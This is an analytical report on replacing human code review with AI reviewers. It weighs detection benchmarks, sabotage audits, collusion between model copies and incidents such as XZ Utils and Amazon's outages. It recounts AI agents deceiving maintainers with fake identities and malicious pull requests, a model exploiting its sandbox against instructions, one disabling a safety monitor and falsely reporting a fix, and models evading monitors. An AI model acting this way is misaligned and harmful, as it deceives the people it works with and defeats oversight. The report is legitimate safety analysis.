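The argument is much weaker if reviewers mistake sabotage for an ordinary bug. With *s* at 10%, the loss would have to be more than 40 times the gain. This is a serious problem with AI authors, because reviewers expect agents to make mistakes and just ask for a correction. Colleagues may become suspicious of an employee who keeps making odd mistakes, but a model's mistakes are spread over many sessions with different users, so nobody may see a pattern unless the company looks for one.

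It is also unclear what a model would lose if it were caught. If it had long-term goals, retraining or withdrawal might end its chance of achieving them, which could deter it as strongly as prison deters a person. But a model that expected its developer to replace it within months would have less to lose by acting now. And a model that bypasses a rule just to finish its task, as Anthropic has seen, may not consider the consequences of being caught.

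Human review is more likely to deter sabotage if copies of a model reason alike, because one copy's decision to attempt sabotage is then in effect a decision by many, and more attempts mean more chances of exposure. This would deter only a model that cared about the joint result and believed that people read the changes. An agent can often see a project's merge rules, so it may know when changes are merged without human review.

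Review can also influence the people involved. Rahman and colleagues found that 29.3% of practitioners named unclear ownership as a reason to pause reviewing an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. They also cite interviews and focus groups by Alami and colleagues, who found that peer review turns individual responsibility into shared responsibility and that an AI reviewer disrupts this. An engineer who must answer for an approval has a reason to read carefully. This incentive doesn't depend on the model's psychology, but it disappears when no engineer approves the change.

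### The size of the loss

If a reviewer catches a share *q* of the flaws that every other check misses, removing the reviewer multiplies the number of surviving flaws by 1/(1 − *q*). At the 3% rate for the logged password, the number rises by 3%. At 21%, it rises by 27%, and at the 65% rate for SQL injection, it almost triples. But automated tools also check for the textbook patterns, so the 65% overstates what a reviewer adds. For subtle flaws, a reasonable guess is an increase of up to about a quarter if the reviewer had no special instructions. The increase would be larger if the company had been asking its reviewers to look for particular dangers, and close to zero if they had only been skimming.

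Even a small contribution from a human reviewer depends on the reviewer's independence from the author. The one person who noticed the logged password without a prompt worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about logging sensitive information. An author can't easily anticipate what a reviewer happens to know, and a copy of the author's own model is less likely to supply such knowledge. A person who catches one subtle flaw in ten may therefore be worth keeping alongside a much better AI reviewer, if the AI would have missed that flaw.

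## Tests of AI reviewers: whether they can stand in for people

The protection a team loses by dropping its human reviewers also depends on what an AI reviewer would catch in their place. Published detection rates from 2026 range from 15% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a flaw and which model they tested.

### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer is a language model that reads a change's title, description and diff and comments on the change. More capable reviewers are agents that can also open other files, search the codebase and sometimes run the code. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for the company's reviewing tool, several agents read the diff and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks the suspected problems against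 how the code behaves, to remove false alarms. The tool merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and attaches them to the relevant lines. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

This tool comments but doesn't approve or block changes, unlike the newer Claude Ship. GitHub treats its result as neutral even when it has found a serious bug, so a team that wants serious findings to stop a merge has to build that check itself. A review that crashes or times out doesn't stop the merge either, and it doesn't restart on its own. If a colleague still has to approve the change, the team loses only a second opinion when the review fails. Otherwise, the change could go unreviewed, unless the team's rules block changes that lack a review.

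By default, the tool looks for bugs that would break production, which a sabotaged training-data filter might never do. Teams can change its priorities with an instruction file, and the manual lists "machine-authored branches" among the things teams commonly skip. The phrase presumably refers to routine automated updates, but a team that applied it literally would exempt its coding agents' work from review.

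### Anthropic's figures for its own reviewer

Anthropic sells an AI code reviewer and published its own performance figures for it in March 2026. It wrote that it ran the reviewer on nearly every pull request in the company, and that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it started doing so. The reviewer found something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

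None of these figures is a detection rate. The rise from 16% to 54% means that many more changes get comments, but it doesn't measure how many flaws still get through. The 1% probably understates the share of wrong findings, because a busy engineer may ignore a doubtful comment without marking it as wrong. The 16% does show that, at a leading AI developer, about five changes in six had been getting no substantive comment from human reviewers, although many may not have needed one.

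A retrospective test that Anthropic reported in June comes closer to measuring detection. It found that an AI review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. All of those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so the test estimates what an AI reviewer adds to existing checks, not how well it would do without them. The test also covers only bugs that caused a noticeable incident, which a broken evaluation scorer could fail to do even if it gave wrong marks for months.

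### Noise in public repositories

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, give a much less favourable picture of AI reviewers. They studied 3,109 pull requests with review comments from the AIDev dataset. Some of these had received comments but no formal review decision. In that group, 45.20% of the 281 pull requests with comments only from review agents were eventually merged, compared with 68.37% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. They also sorted the comments on the 98 abandoned pull requests in the agent-only group, counting a comment as useful if it raised a problem such as a crash, a security hole or a design flaw. On 60.2% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments counted as useful.

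The difference in merge rates isn't good evidence that the agents review badly. A reviewer that found more serious flaws would also lower the merge rate, and pull requests that attract no human comment may be ones no maintainer wanted. Chowdhury and colleagues also didn't sort the comments on merged pull requests, so their data can't show that noisy comments led to abandonment. They acknowledge that their results are only correlations.

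Wrong comments matter because people stop reading reviewers that are usually wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a large analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from review agents. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) also found that developers adopted people's suggestions more often than agents'. An AI reviewer could flag a sabotaged line and still fail to stop it if the team had learned to ignore its comments.

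### What the benchmarks found

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests. Given only the diff, the models raised 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and all eight did worse when also given more of the surrounding code. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), review tools found about 40% of the issues people had raised.

Both benchmarks score an AI reviewer by its agreement with people. Most of people's review comments concern readability, so a model can lose marks for leaving out a suggestion unrelated to any bug. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, uses only bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Its public part has 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half the bug was found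 only afterwards. The reviewing agent gets the codebase as it was at the time and isn't told that there is a bug. It succeeds if the bug is among its five highest-ranked findings.

| Model doing the review | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
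| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The bugs found after the merge are the better test of whether AI reviewers can improve on people, because the original review missed them. Opus 5 caught nearly two-thirds of them. Opus 4.6, the model behind Anthropic's internal reviewer in April, caught 36.4%, close to Anthropic's own figure of about a third. Anthropic tested different bugs, and possibly a different model, but the similar result makes its figure more believable.

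These results are also better support for dropping human review than the evidence in *The End of Code Review*. That paper cites SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix reported problems in real software, where success rates rose from about 1.7% in early results to more than 70% by late 2025. But agents in that test are told about the problem, while a reviewer usually has to find it in code that looks finished, without knowing that it exists.

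The Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon researchers nevertheless conclude that people are still needed. They calculate that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, Opus 5 alone 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The 50% follows from how the researchers built the sample, with people having caught every bug in one half and none in the other, so it doesn't measure human skill. The combined figure is more useful. Removing the people raises the share of bugs missed from 17.9% to 28.1%, an increase of 57%. The experiments on human reviewers suggested a much smaller increase for subtle flaws, of up to a quarter. But the sample excludes bugs that nobody ever found, and including them would make the human contribution look smaller.

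Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, but the benchmark measures only detection, not how many of those findings were wrong.

### Private code and misleading descriptions

The results on public code probably overstate how well agents would catch bugs at an AI company. The researchers also tested agents on 800 changes from two very large private codebases at one company, and detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. The rest required knowing the project, reading other files, or running the program. The odds of catching a bug were about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff, after adjusting for other differences, but visibility explained only about a fifth of the gap in detection. The researchers suggest that private projects also demand specialist knowledge that models didn't learn in training.

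Agents did worse on larger changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. They also did worse on bug fixes, possibly because they focused on whether the fix worked and looked less at its other effects. The training-data filter change described earlier was a bug fix in private code whose harm would have appeared elsewhere, so an average detection rate from public projects would probably overstate the chance of catching it.

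In some of the failures the researchers read, the agent had trusted a misleading description or code comment. Agents could check such claims by running the code, but they seldom do. Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns. AI reviewers therefore seem prone to something like the anchoring that affects people. The misleading text in the benchmark was presumably an honest mistake, but a misaligned author might mislead on purpose.

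The researchers found that agents were better than people at catching severe bugs and reliability problems, but worse at noticing code that would be hard to maintain. If sabotage resembles a severe bug more than hard-to-maintain code, an AI reviewer may be better than a person at finding it.

### Audits of models trained to sabotage

All the flaws in these benchmarks were accidental. Anthropic has tested whether its checks would expose deliberate sabotage, but it did so by auditing whole models, not individual code changes.

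In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work. They mixed these with two benign versions and ran an automated auditing agent on all five. The agent put the models through test scenarios, scored the roughly 2,100 resulting transcripts, and wrote a report on each model. A human researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to examine the results. He identified all five correctly and put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to harm Anthropic at more than 97%.

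On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three. Its reports on the other two didn't flag sabotage, and their average scores looked like those of the benign models. Yet the agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries and scores for individual transcripts. It lost that evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated erratic behaviour. The researcher recovered the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

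The person was needed in this test mainly because the automated agent summarised its own findings badly, which developers may be able to fix. Treutlein and colleagues add that the agent would have succeeded alone if they had compared the saboteurs with the production version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved less than the benign versions they used. The test had only three saboteurs and one auditor, who does similar work before Anthropic's real releases. The result still matters for companies that review code automatically, because a manager who sees only average scores for thousands of reviewed changes could miss sabotage that the AI reviewer had already found.

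These models were also easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It got the monitor running again by disabling the monitor's detection of misaligned behaviour, then told the user the problem was fixed. A person who read that diff would probably have objected.

Anthropic's audit later missed a harder case, the company reported in April. Its staff had trained a model to put flaws into code only under particular conditions, which the audit didn't reproduce. The company's monitoring of agents' sessions did detect the harmful behaviour. Anthropic argues that a real model like this would do no harm in the company's current work, because the conditions don't arise there. A new tool or a new way of using the model could create those conditions, and people might not think to repeat the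 audit.

In Anthropic's tests, its session monitors flagged 14 of 15 attacks that a model had devised, but almost none that used the best strategy found by METR's researcher. An AI reviewer's record against today's models may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do against more capable ones.

### Why most alarms would be false

Having people read the most suspicious cases works only if there are few enough of them. Suppose that one change in 10,000 is sabotaged, and that an AI reviewer flags 80% of sabotaged changes and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million changes, it would flag 80 of the 100 sabotaged ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so only about one flag in 126 would be real. At half an hour per flag, an investigator would spend about 63 hours for each real case, and might well read less carefully after so many false alarms.

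A 1% false alarm rate is realistic. Anthropic's session monitors flag about 1% of internal traffic, nearly all of it presumably innocent. A second automated stage then discards 95% of the flags before researchers see any. In a small test, this stage kept four of five planted cases. Applied to the example above, those rates would leave 64 real flags and about 500 false ones, or about one real flag in nine. But the share of sabotaged changes that reach an investigator would fall from 80% to 64%. Five planted cases are also far too few to establish how many real ones the second stage discards.

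The rarity of sabotage is less of a problem when the goal is only to repair flaws. A flaw is worth fixing whether or not anyone intended it, and an agent can often fix it in minutes. False alarms matter only when a company wants to know whether one of its models is misaligned, because somebody then has to work out why each flaw is there. A pipeline that sends every finding straight back to the coding agent avoids most of this work, but it also discards evidence that a model may be misaligned, so the company would repair one sabotaged change without looking for others.

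### When two reviewers miss the same flaws

A team can add a second AI reviewer to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 40% of flaws and their errors are independent, both miss 16% of flaws (0.4 × 0.4). If they miss exactly the same flaws, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 40%. Real pairs fall between these two cases. If *r* is the correlation between their misses, both miss 16% + *r* × 24% of flaws, which is 28% when *r* is one half.

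The Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon results suggest that AI reviewers tend to catch and miss the same problems. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. If a reviewer misses 40% of problems, adding even one equally good, independent reviewer should raise detection by 24 percentage points. Some of the shortfall may come from the step that merges the agents' findings, which can discard correct ones. But prompting a single agent to explore more improved detection by 5.8% and cost only 10% more, so the extra agents seem to have provided little of the benefit expected from a second opinion.

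People and AI reviewers also miss some of the same bugs, though their misses overlap less. Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed. If the errors were independent, these two rates should be about the same. Some bugs are evidently hard for both, so a team that multiplied its human and AI miss rates would overestimate its protection.

### The same model as author and reviewer

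The author and the reviewer could be most likely to miss the same errors when they are the same model. A model that doesn't recognize a coding error is likely both to make it and to approve it. In sabotage, the author inserts the flaw deliberately. The reviewing copy may not recognize it, and the author is well placed to predict what its copy would notice.

A model might also review its own work too leniently. Earlier research outside code review has found that language models tend to prefer text they wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, compared 208,145 pull requests that the same AI product wrote and reviewed with 45,269 that one product wrote and another reviewed. Three of the four reviewers they could compare left more comments on their own pull requests, although one might expect fewer if products favoured their own work. GitHub Copilot,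 for example, averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. OpenAI's Codex treated the two about equally.

This is only weak evidence against favouritism. A small number of heavily commented pull requests account for most of the difference, and the two groups may differ in size, language and project. A reviewer could also make many small remarks on its own work while missing a serious flaw. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say that their data can't show whether AI authors and reviewers share blind spots. They propose an experiment that plants known flaws and compares reviewers built on the same model as the author, a related model and an unrelated one. They also note that different products can run on the same underlying model. A company that buys its coding agent and its AI reviewer from different suppliers may therefore have the same model writing and reviewing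 its code.

### Collusion

Favouritism could be an unintended habit, whereas collusion would mean that the reviewing copy recognises sabotage and lets it through because it shares the author's aim. Claude models grade and monitor other Claude models during training and testing, so Anthropic considered whether they might collude and judged it unlikely.

Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that models had scored. They chose a substantial minority of these at random or otherwise independently of the scores, so a grader could not have kept bad cases out of that sample by scoring them falsely. They found that the graders had missed little of importance, and saw no sign of deliberate tampering. Anthropic also set up scenarios in which a misaligned model, acting as a monitor, might have reason to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning.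 It acknowledges that this test was small and probably not very realistic, and that another Claude model did most of the grading.

Anthropic also thinks copies of a model would struggle to coordinate a complicated plan. They would have to exchange messages through channels that monitors or employees read, and recent models are poor at writing in codes that monitors can't break. This is a good reason to doubt that a complicated plan would work, but a corrupt code review might not need any messages. If the copy that wrote the code and the copy reviewing it have the same goal, the reviewer could see a harmful line, work out its purpose, and approve it.

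How well a model can check code written by another copy of itself depends on the kind of misalignment. If the model pursued a hidden goal in all its work, a second copy would be little protection. If it misbehaves only in rare circumstances, a copy reviewing its code will usually be in different circumstances and may report the flaw honestly. Anthropic considers this occasional kind more plausible in its current models, which would make review by the same model more useful. But even a model without a hidden goal may not report honestly. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, one of the two benign models gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor.

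## Incidents: harmful changes that were merged, and changes that were stopped

The results of benchmarks and experiments depend partly on which flaws researchers choose to include. Real incidents are fewer and messier, and most don't involve misaligned models. But human saboteurs have already faced many of the checks that a misaligned model would face, and in 2026 AI agents began submitting harmful changes too.

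### Two attempts by people

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes in late 2021. In 2022 several other accounts, probably fakes, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control, and he eventually did. By 2023 Jia Tan could merge changes and publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let anyone with the right key run commands on affected machines.

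The project relied on its maintainers to approve changes, and the saboteur had become one of them. Reading every change in the public repository wouldn't have been enough either, because the released package contained code that wasn't in the repository.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after the release. He was measuring the performance of something else when he noticed that remote logins to a test machine took about half a second too long. He later said that finding it had required a lot of coincidences. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Linux and some frequently updated ones, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has confirmed that anyone used it, so the known consequence is an urgent clean-up.

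Jia Tan did good work for more than a year before getting the power to merge, but a coding agent can get it in an afternoon if a team switches on AI approval and auto-merge.

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send a few small fixes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of the fixes deliberately introduced vulnerabilities, as an experiment. None of the flawed fixes entered the kernel, but it isn't entirely clear how much of that was due to the reviewers. The researchers said they warned the maintainers once a patch had been approved by email. Kernel developers who later read the messages concluded that reviewers had rejected the flawed patches.

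In April 2021 a senior kernel maintainer stopped accepting the university's contributions, and volunteers re-examined 435 changes that people there had submitted earlier, apparently in good faith. The volunteers found 39 that still needed fixing and 25 that later changes had already fixed. Reviewers had let in at least 64 changes with honest mistakes, about 15% of the total. There were too few deliberate flaws to tell whether reviewers catch them more often than honest mistakes.

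The re-examination was the main burden, and an AI company could face a much larger one. The maintainers had 435 changes to reread when they stopped trusting one university. If Anthropic discovered that Claude had sabotaged a merged change, the suspect code would include more than 80% of what the company was merging by May 2026.

### Amazon's pipelines

In July 2025 an outsider got a harmful instruction into Amazon's Q Developer extension, which adds a coding agent to a popular code editor. The outsider used an automated build system credential that had more permissions than it needed. The instruction told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon's pipeline released it in an extension with nearly a million installations. The company withdrew that version several days later, after people outside the company warned about it. Amazon said a syntax error had kept the instruction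 from running and it had found no damage to customers' resources.

An outside attacker wrote the instruction in plain English, so almost anyone who read the change before release would have stopped it. Apparently nobody read it, so Amazon's customers depended on the attacker's mistake for protection.

Amazon's later outages are harder to interpret because the company disputes their cause. In December 2025, its cloud business, AWS, had an outage in a service that customers use to track their spending. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that the outage lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, which relays a Financial Times story, reports that significant changes normally need approval from several people. It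 says Kiro had inherited an engineer's permissions, which were so broad that its action never triggered the approval rule.

Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also says the problem affected one service in one region and that no customer asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

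Both accounts attribute the incident to excessive permissions. They differ mainly on whether it counts as an AI failure, but whether the approval rule worked matters more for judging the value of review. If the Financial Times is right, Amazon required human approval and an agent bypassed that requirement without trying to.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in a week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one that lasted about six hours, during which millions of customers couldn't check out, open their accounts or see prices. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that this reference was deleted before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and it denies that AI-written code caused any of them.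 It says that in that incident an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Old instructions also contributed to the deletion of the cluster jobs at Anthropic.

Reports of Amazon's remedy also conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, in an article published a day before the one on the deleted reference. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the company temporarily tightened its procedures. Amazon is therefore a poor example of a company that restored human review after automation failed.

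The reports don't suggest that any of these outages was sabotage. But if a company and its employees can't agree on whether AI contributed to an outage, they would probably find it even harder to establish whether an agent caused one on purpose.

### A malicious pull request from Claude Mythos 5

The clearest case of an AI system trying to get a harmful change past a human reviewer comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that seven models attempted on simulated networks in July 2026. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the models internet access. It had not told them to leave real people and projects alone.

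One agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that it could enter the simulated network through a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It submitted a pull request that combined a plausible bug fix with malicious code, then used false identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*.

A maintainer rejected the change, but only after Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had recognised the danger (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). When Demir warned that the pull request contained malware, the agent altered the code and claimed that the harmful part was left over from private testing. The agent also used a second account to say that it had reviewed the change and supported it.

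Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt his own conclusion. He resolved his doubt by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help evaluate it. The maintainer then confirmed that the code was malicious and closed the pull request. Reading the code was barely enough to catch this attack.

AISI learned of the attack separately, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. AISI found no real-world harm from the attack. It wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and had depended on human vigilance.

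AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often such actions occur in ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions made it appear that no permitted solution existed. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier agents. In its own account of Sol's two actions, OpenAI stresses that the model had no instructions about internet use.

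It is also unclear how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. Its reasoning sometimes suggested that it did, and sometimes that it thought everything was part of the test.

In a separate evaluation, the same model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, where nobody has to approve a package before it is published. This was the incident that most concerned Anthropic. According to Gooding, the package ran on 15 real systems and took credentials from a security company's automated scanner before the repository removed it. The two attacks are about the closest public evidence to a comparison of one model trying the same kind of attack with and without a human reviewer. But they differ in other respects, and one example of each can't establish how much a reviewer helps.

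Both attacks targeted outsiders, so in neither case did the model sabotage work it was trusted with. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 put much of its effort into winning over a maintainer who had no reason to trust it. An agent at an AI company already has permission to submit changes, and its colleagues expect most of them to be good.

### A pull request that spread after OpenAI closed it

In a much less harmful case, an OpenAI model submitted a public change against instructions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's rules asked for a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could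 open the pull request. Earlier models had given up on doing so.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen the new method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest.

The method was an improvement, so the contestants benefited. But refusing to merge a change doesn't always stop it from spreading. If the method had contained a subtle flaw, people and AI agents might have copied the flaw into their own work, where the original reviewers couldn't have blocked it.

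After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It later restored limited access with a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The company reasoned that steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. Carlucci and colleagues raise the same concern about merged changes.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In September AISI published a test of the behaviour it had discovered by accident in July. It tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation that touched no live systems. Astra was unreleased at the time and is now the most capable model OpenAI has broadly deployed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

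AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. Unclear instructions therefore can't fully explain this behaviour, though they may have contributed to the July incident.

Astra's methods resembled Jia Tan's. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how Astra first sent harmless contributions and used other false identities to voice support, and how the reviewer then approved the malicious code. Astra also used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. A project that counts past contributions and favourable comments as evidence of good faith would be vulnerable to these methods, whether the reviewer was a person or a model.

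The reviewers were part of the simulation, so the 29.2% doesn't measure how often Astra would deceive real maintainers. AISI had also switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. In its view, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is worrying for automated pipelines, because asking before doing something doubtful makes an agent safer only if whoever answers has understood the question.

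By contrast, OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 flags for Astra (about one per 1,600 tasks) and 73 for Sol (about one per 740). In one flagged case, Astra modified a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard.

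Both results could be right. Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday coding but worse on a difficult hacking challenge, where attacking outsiders helps it succeed. But the number of flags also depends on what the monitors can detect. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. So some of the fall in flags might reflect weaker detection, although OpenAI considers Astra better aligned.

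### How people found the changes

| Case | Check in place | How far the change got | What exposed it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Maintainers' approval, but the saboteur was a maintainer | Public release | Slow logins | Urgent clean-up |
| Minnesota patches | Maintainers' approval | Not merged | Reviewers, or the researchers' own warning | Rereading 435 changes |
| Amazon Q | Project controls that the outsider got round | Public release | Reports from outsiders | No confirmed damage |
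| AWS outage, December 2025 | Approval by several people, reportedly not triggered | Took effect on a running service | The service failed | 13 hours without one service in one region |
| Mythos 5's pull request | Maintainer's approval | Not merged | A student who read the code and ran it | No known harm |
| OpenAI's contest entry | An instruction and a sandbox | Public pull request, soon closed | OpenAI noticed during a monitored test | Others had already copied the method |

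People reading the code exposed Mythos 5's pull request and perhaps the Minnesota patches. Both attempts targeted public projects, where anyone can look at a proposed change. Demir wasn't the assigned reviewer. Outsiders like him can't see a private codebase, so an AI company that drops its assigned human reviewers can't rely on outsiders to replace them.

People discovered the XZ backdoor and the AWS problem from how the software behaved. That works when the harm, or a side effect of it, is noticeable, which might not be the case with a sabotaged data filter or evaluation scorer.

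Luck played a part in several of these cases. Freund happened to be measuring performance, the Amazon Q attacker made a syntax error, and Demir kept investigating after two accounts had told him he was wrong. None of these was a designed control, and a more capable attacker would presumably make fewer mistakes.

### Sabotage that nobody reports

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a model sabotaging its own developer's codebase through a merged change. Astra's altered deployment script is the closest, but that happened in a simulation, and a flag for misbehaviour doesn't establish that the model intended harm. The deleted jobs at Anthropic were real but involved no merged change.

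The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that such sabotage is rare, especially clumsy sabotage that a company would notice. It is much weaker evidence that subtle sabotage is rare, because undetected attempts produce no incident reports. A company that finds a harmful change may also mistake it for an ordinary bug or decide not to publish the incident.

The same problem makes known cases a bad guide to how well review works. Suppose reviewers stop 20 of 100 sabotage attempts and recognise them as deliberate, and somebody later discovers 8 of the 80 that get through. The public would hear of 28 cases, and review would seem to have stopped 71% of attempts when it had stopped only 20%.

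Public reports can also make review look less effective than it is. If reviewers stopped the same 20 changes but took 19 of them for honest mistakes, the public would hear of nine cases, and review would seem to have stopped only one attempt in nine.

AISI could give meaningful rates for its July runs because it knew how many there were and examined all of them, not just the one that had set off an alarm. It reviewed 212,840 messages using automated scanning and expert analysis. It is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

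## Other checks: approval rules, staged releases and later audits

A company that no longer has people review every change can still require a person's approval for changes to its most sensitive files, release changes gradually so that it can withdraw them, and have people audit a sample of what it has merged. Software-security standards support all of these checks to some degree, but the standards were written mostly with ordinary bugs and human attackers in mind. The checks differ a lot in how well they would catch subtle sabotage by a model.

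### Approval rules for chosen files

An approval rule by file relies on a list in the repository that pairs files or folders with the people responsible for them. The hosting site blocks any change to a listed file until one of those people approves it, while other changes can merge on an AI approval alone. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a stricter version as an example of good practice, in which the owner of a piece of code approves every change that others make to it. When an owner asks a coding agent for a change and then reviews it, it isn't clear whether they are reviewing someone else's work or their own.

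A rule could instead depend on who wrote the change, such as by requiring senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denies having done. At a company where AI writes most of the code, such a rule would cover nearly every change, and reviewers would soon go back to skimming.

It is hard to decide which files an approval rule should list. The training-data filter, the evaluation scorer and the monitoring alert are obvious entries. But the filter might use a shared library to recognise a document's language, and a change to that library could alter what the filter keeps without touching a listed file. Adding every such library could extend the list to much of the codebase. The list should also include itself, the AI reviewer's instructions and the tests for the listed programs, because a change to any of these could weaken later checks.

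A merge rule also doesn't affect code that people run without merging. In one example in SLSA's *Source*, part of a public specification for protecting software from tampering, an organisation protects its main and release branches but not its experimental ones. This is sensible when customers only receive released software. At an AI company, though, a researcher may run an important experiment directly from an unprotected branch. The company could require major training runs to use only merged code, but that wouldn't protect a scorer kept in a researcher's own files.

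### Whether an AI can be the second reviewer

Version 1.2 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) added four levels that grade how well an organisation controls changes to its source code. Level 1 requires version control, Level 2 a reliable history of changes, and Level 3 continuous automatic enforcement of the organisation's own rules. At Level 4, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch.

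SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A project could therefore meet GitHub's approval count with an AI reviewer and still fall short of Level 4, because the AI can't be one of the two trusted persons required.

The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an agent submits a change under its own account, two people therefore have to review it. If it submits the change through an engineer's account, the engineer may count as the uploader, and then only one other person has to review it. A company could halve its required reviewing this way, but its record of who wrote the code would be less accurate.

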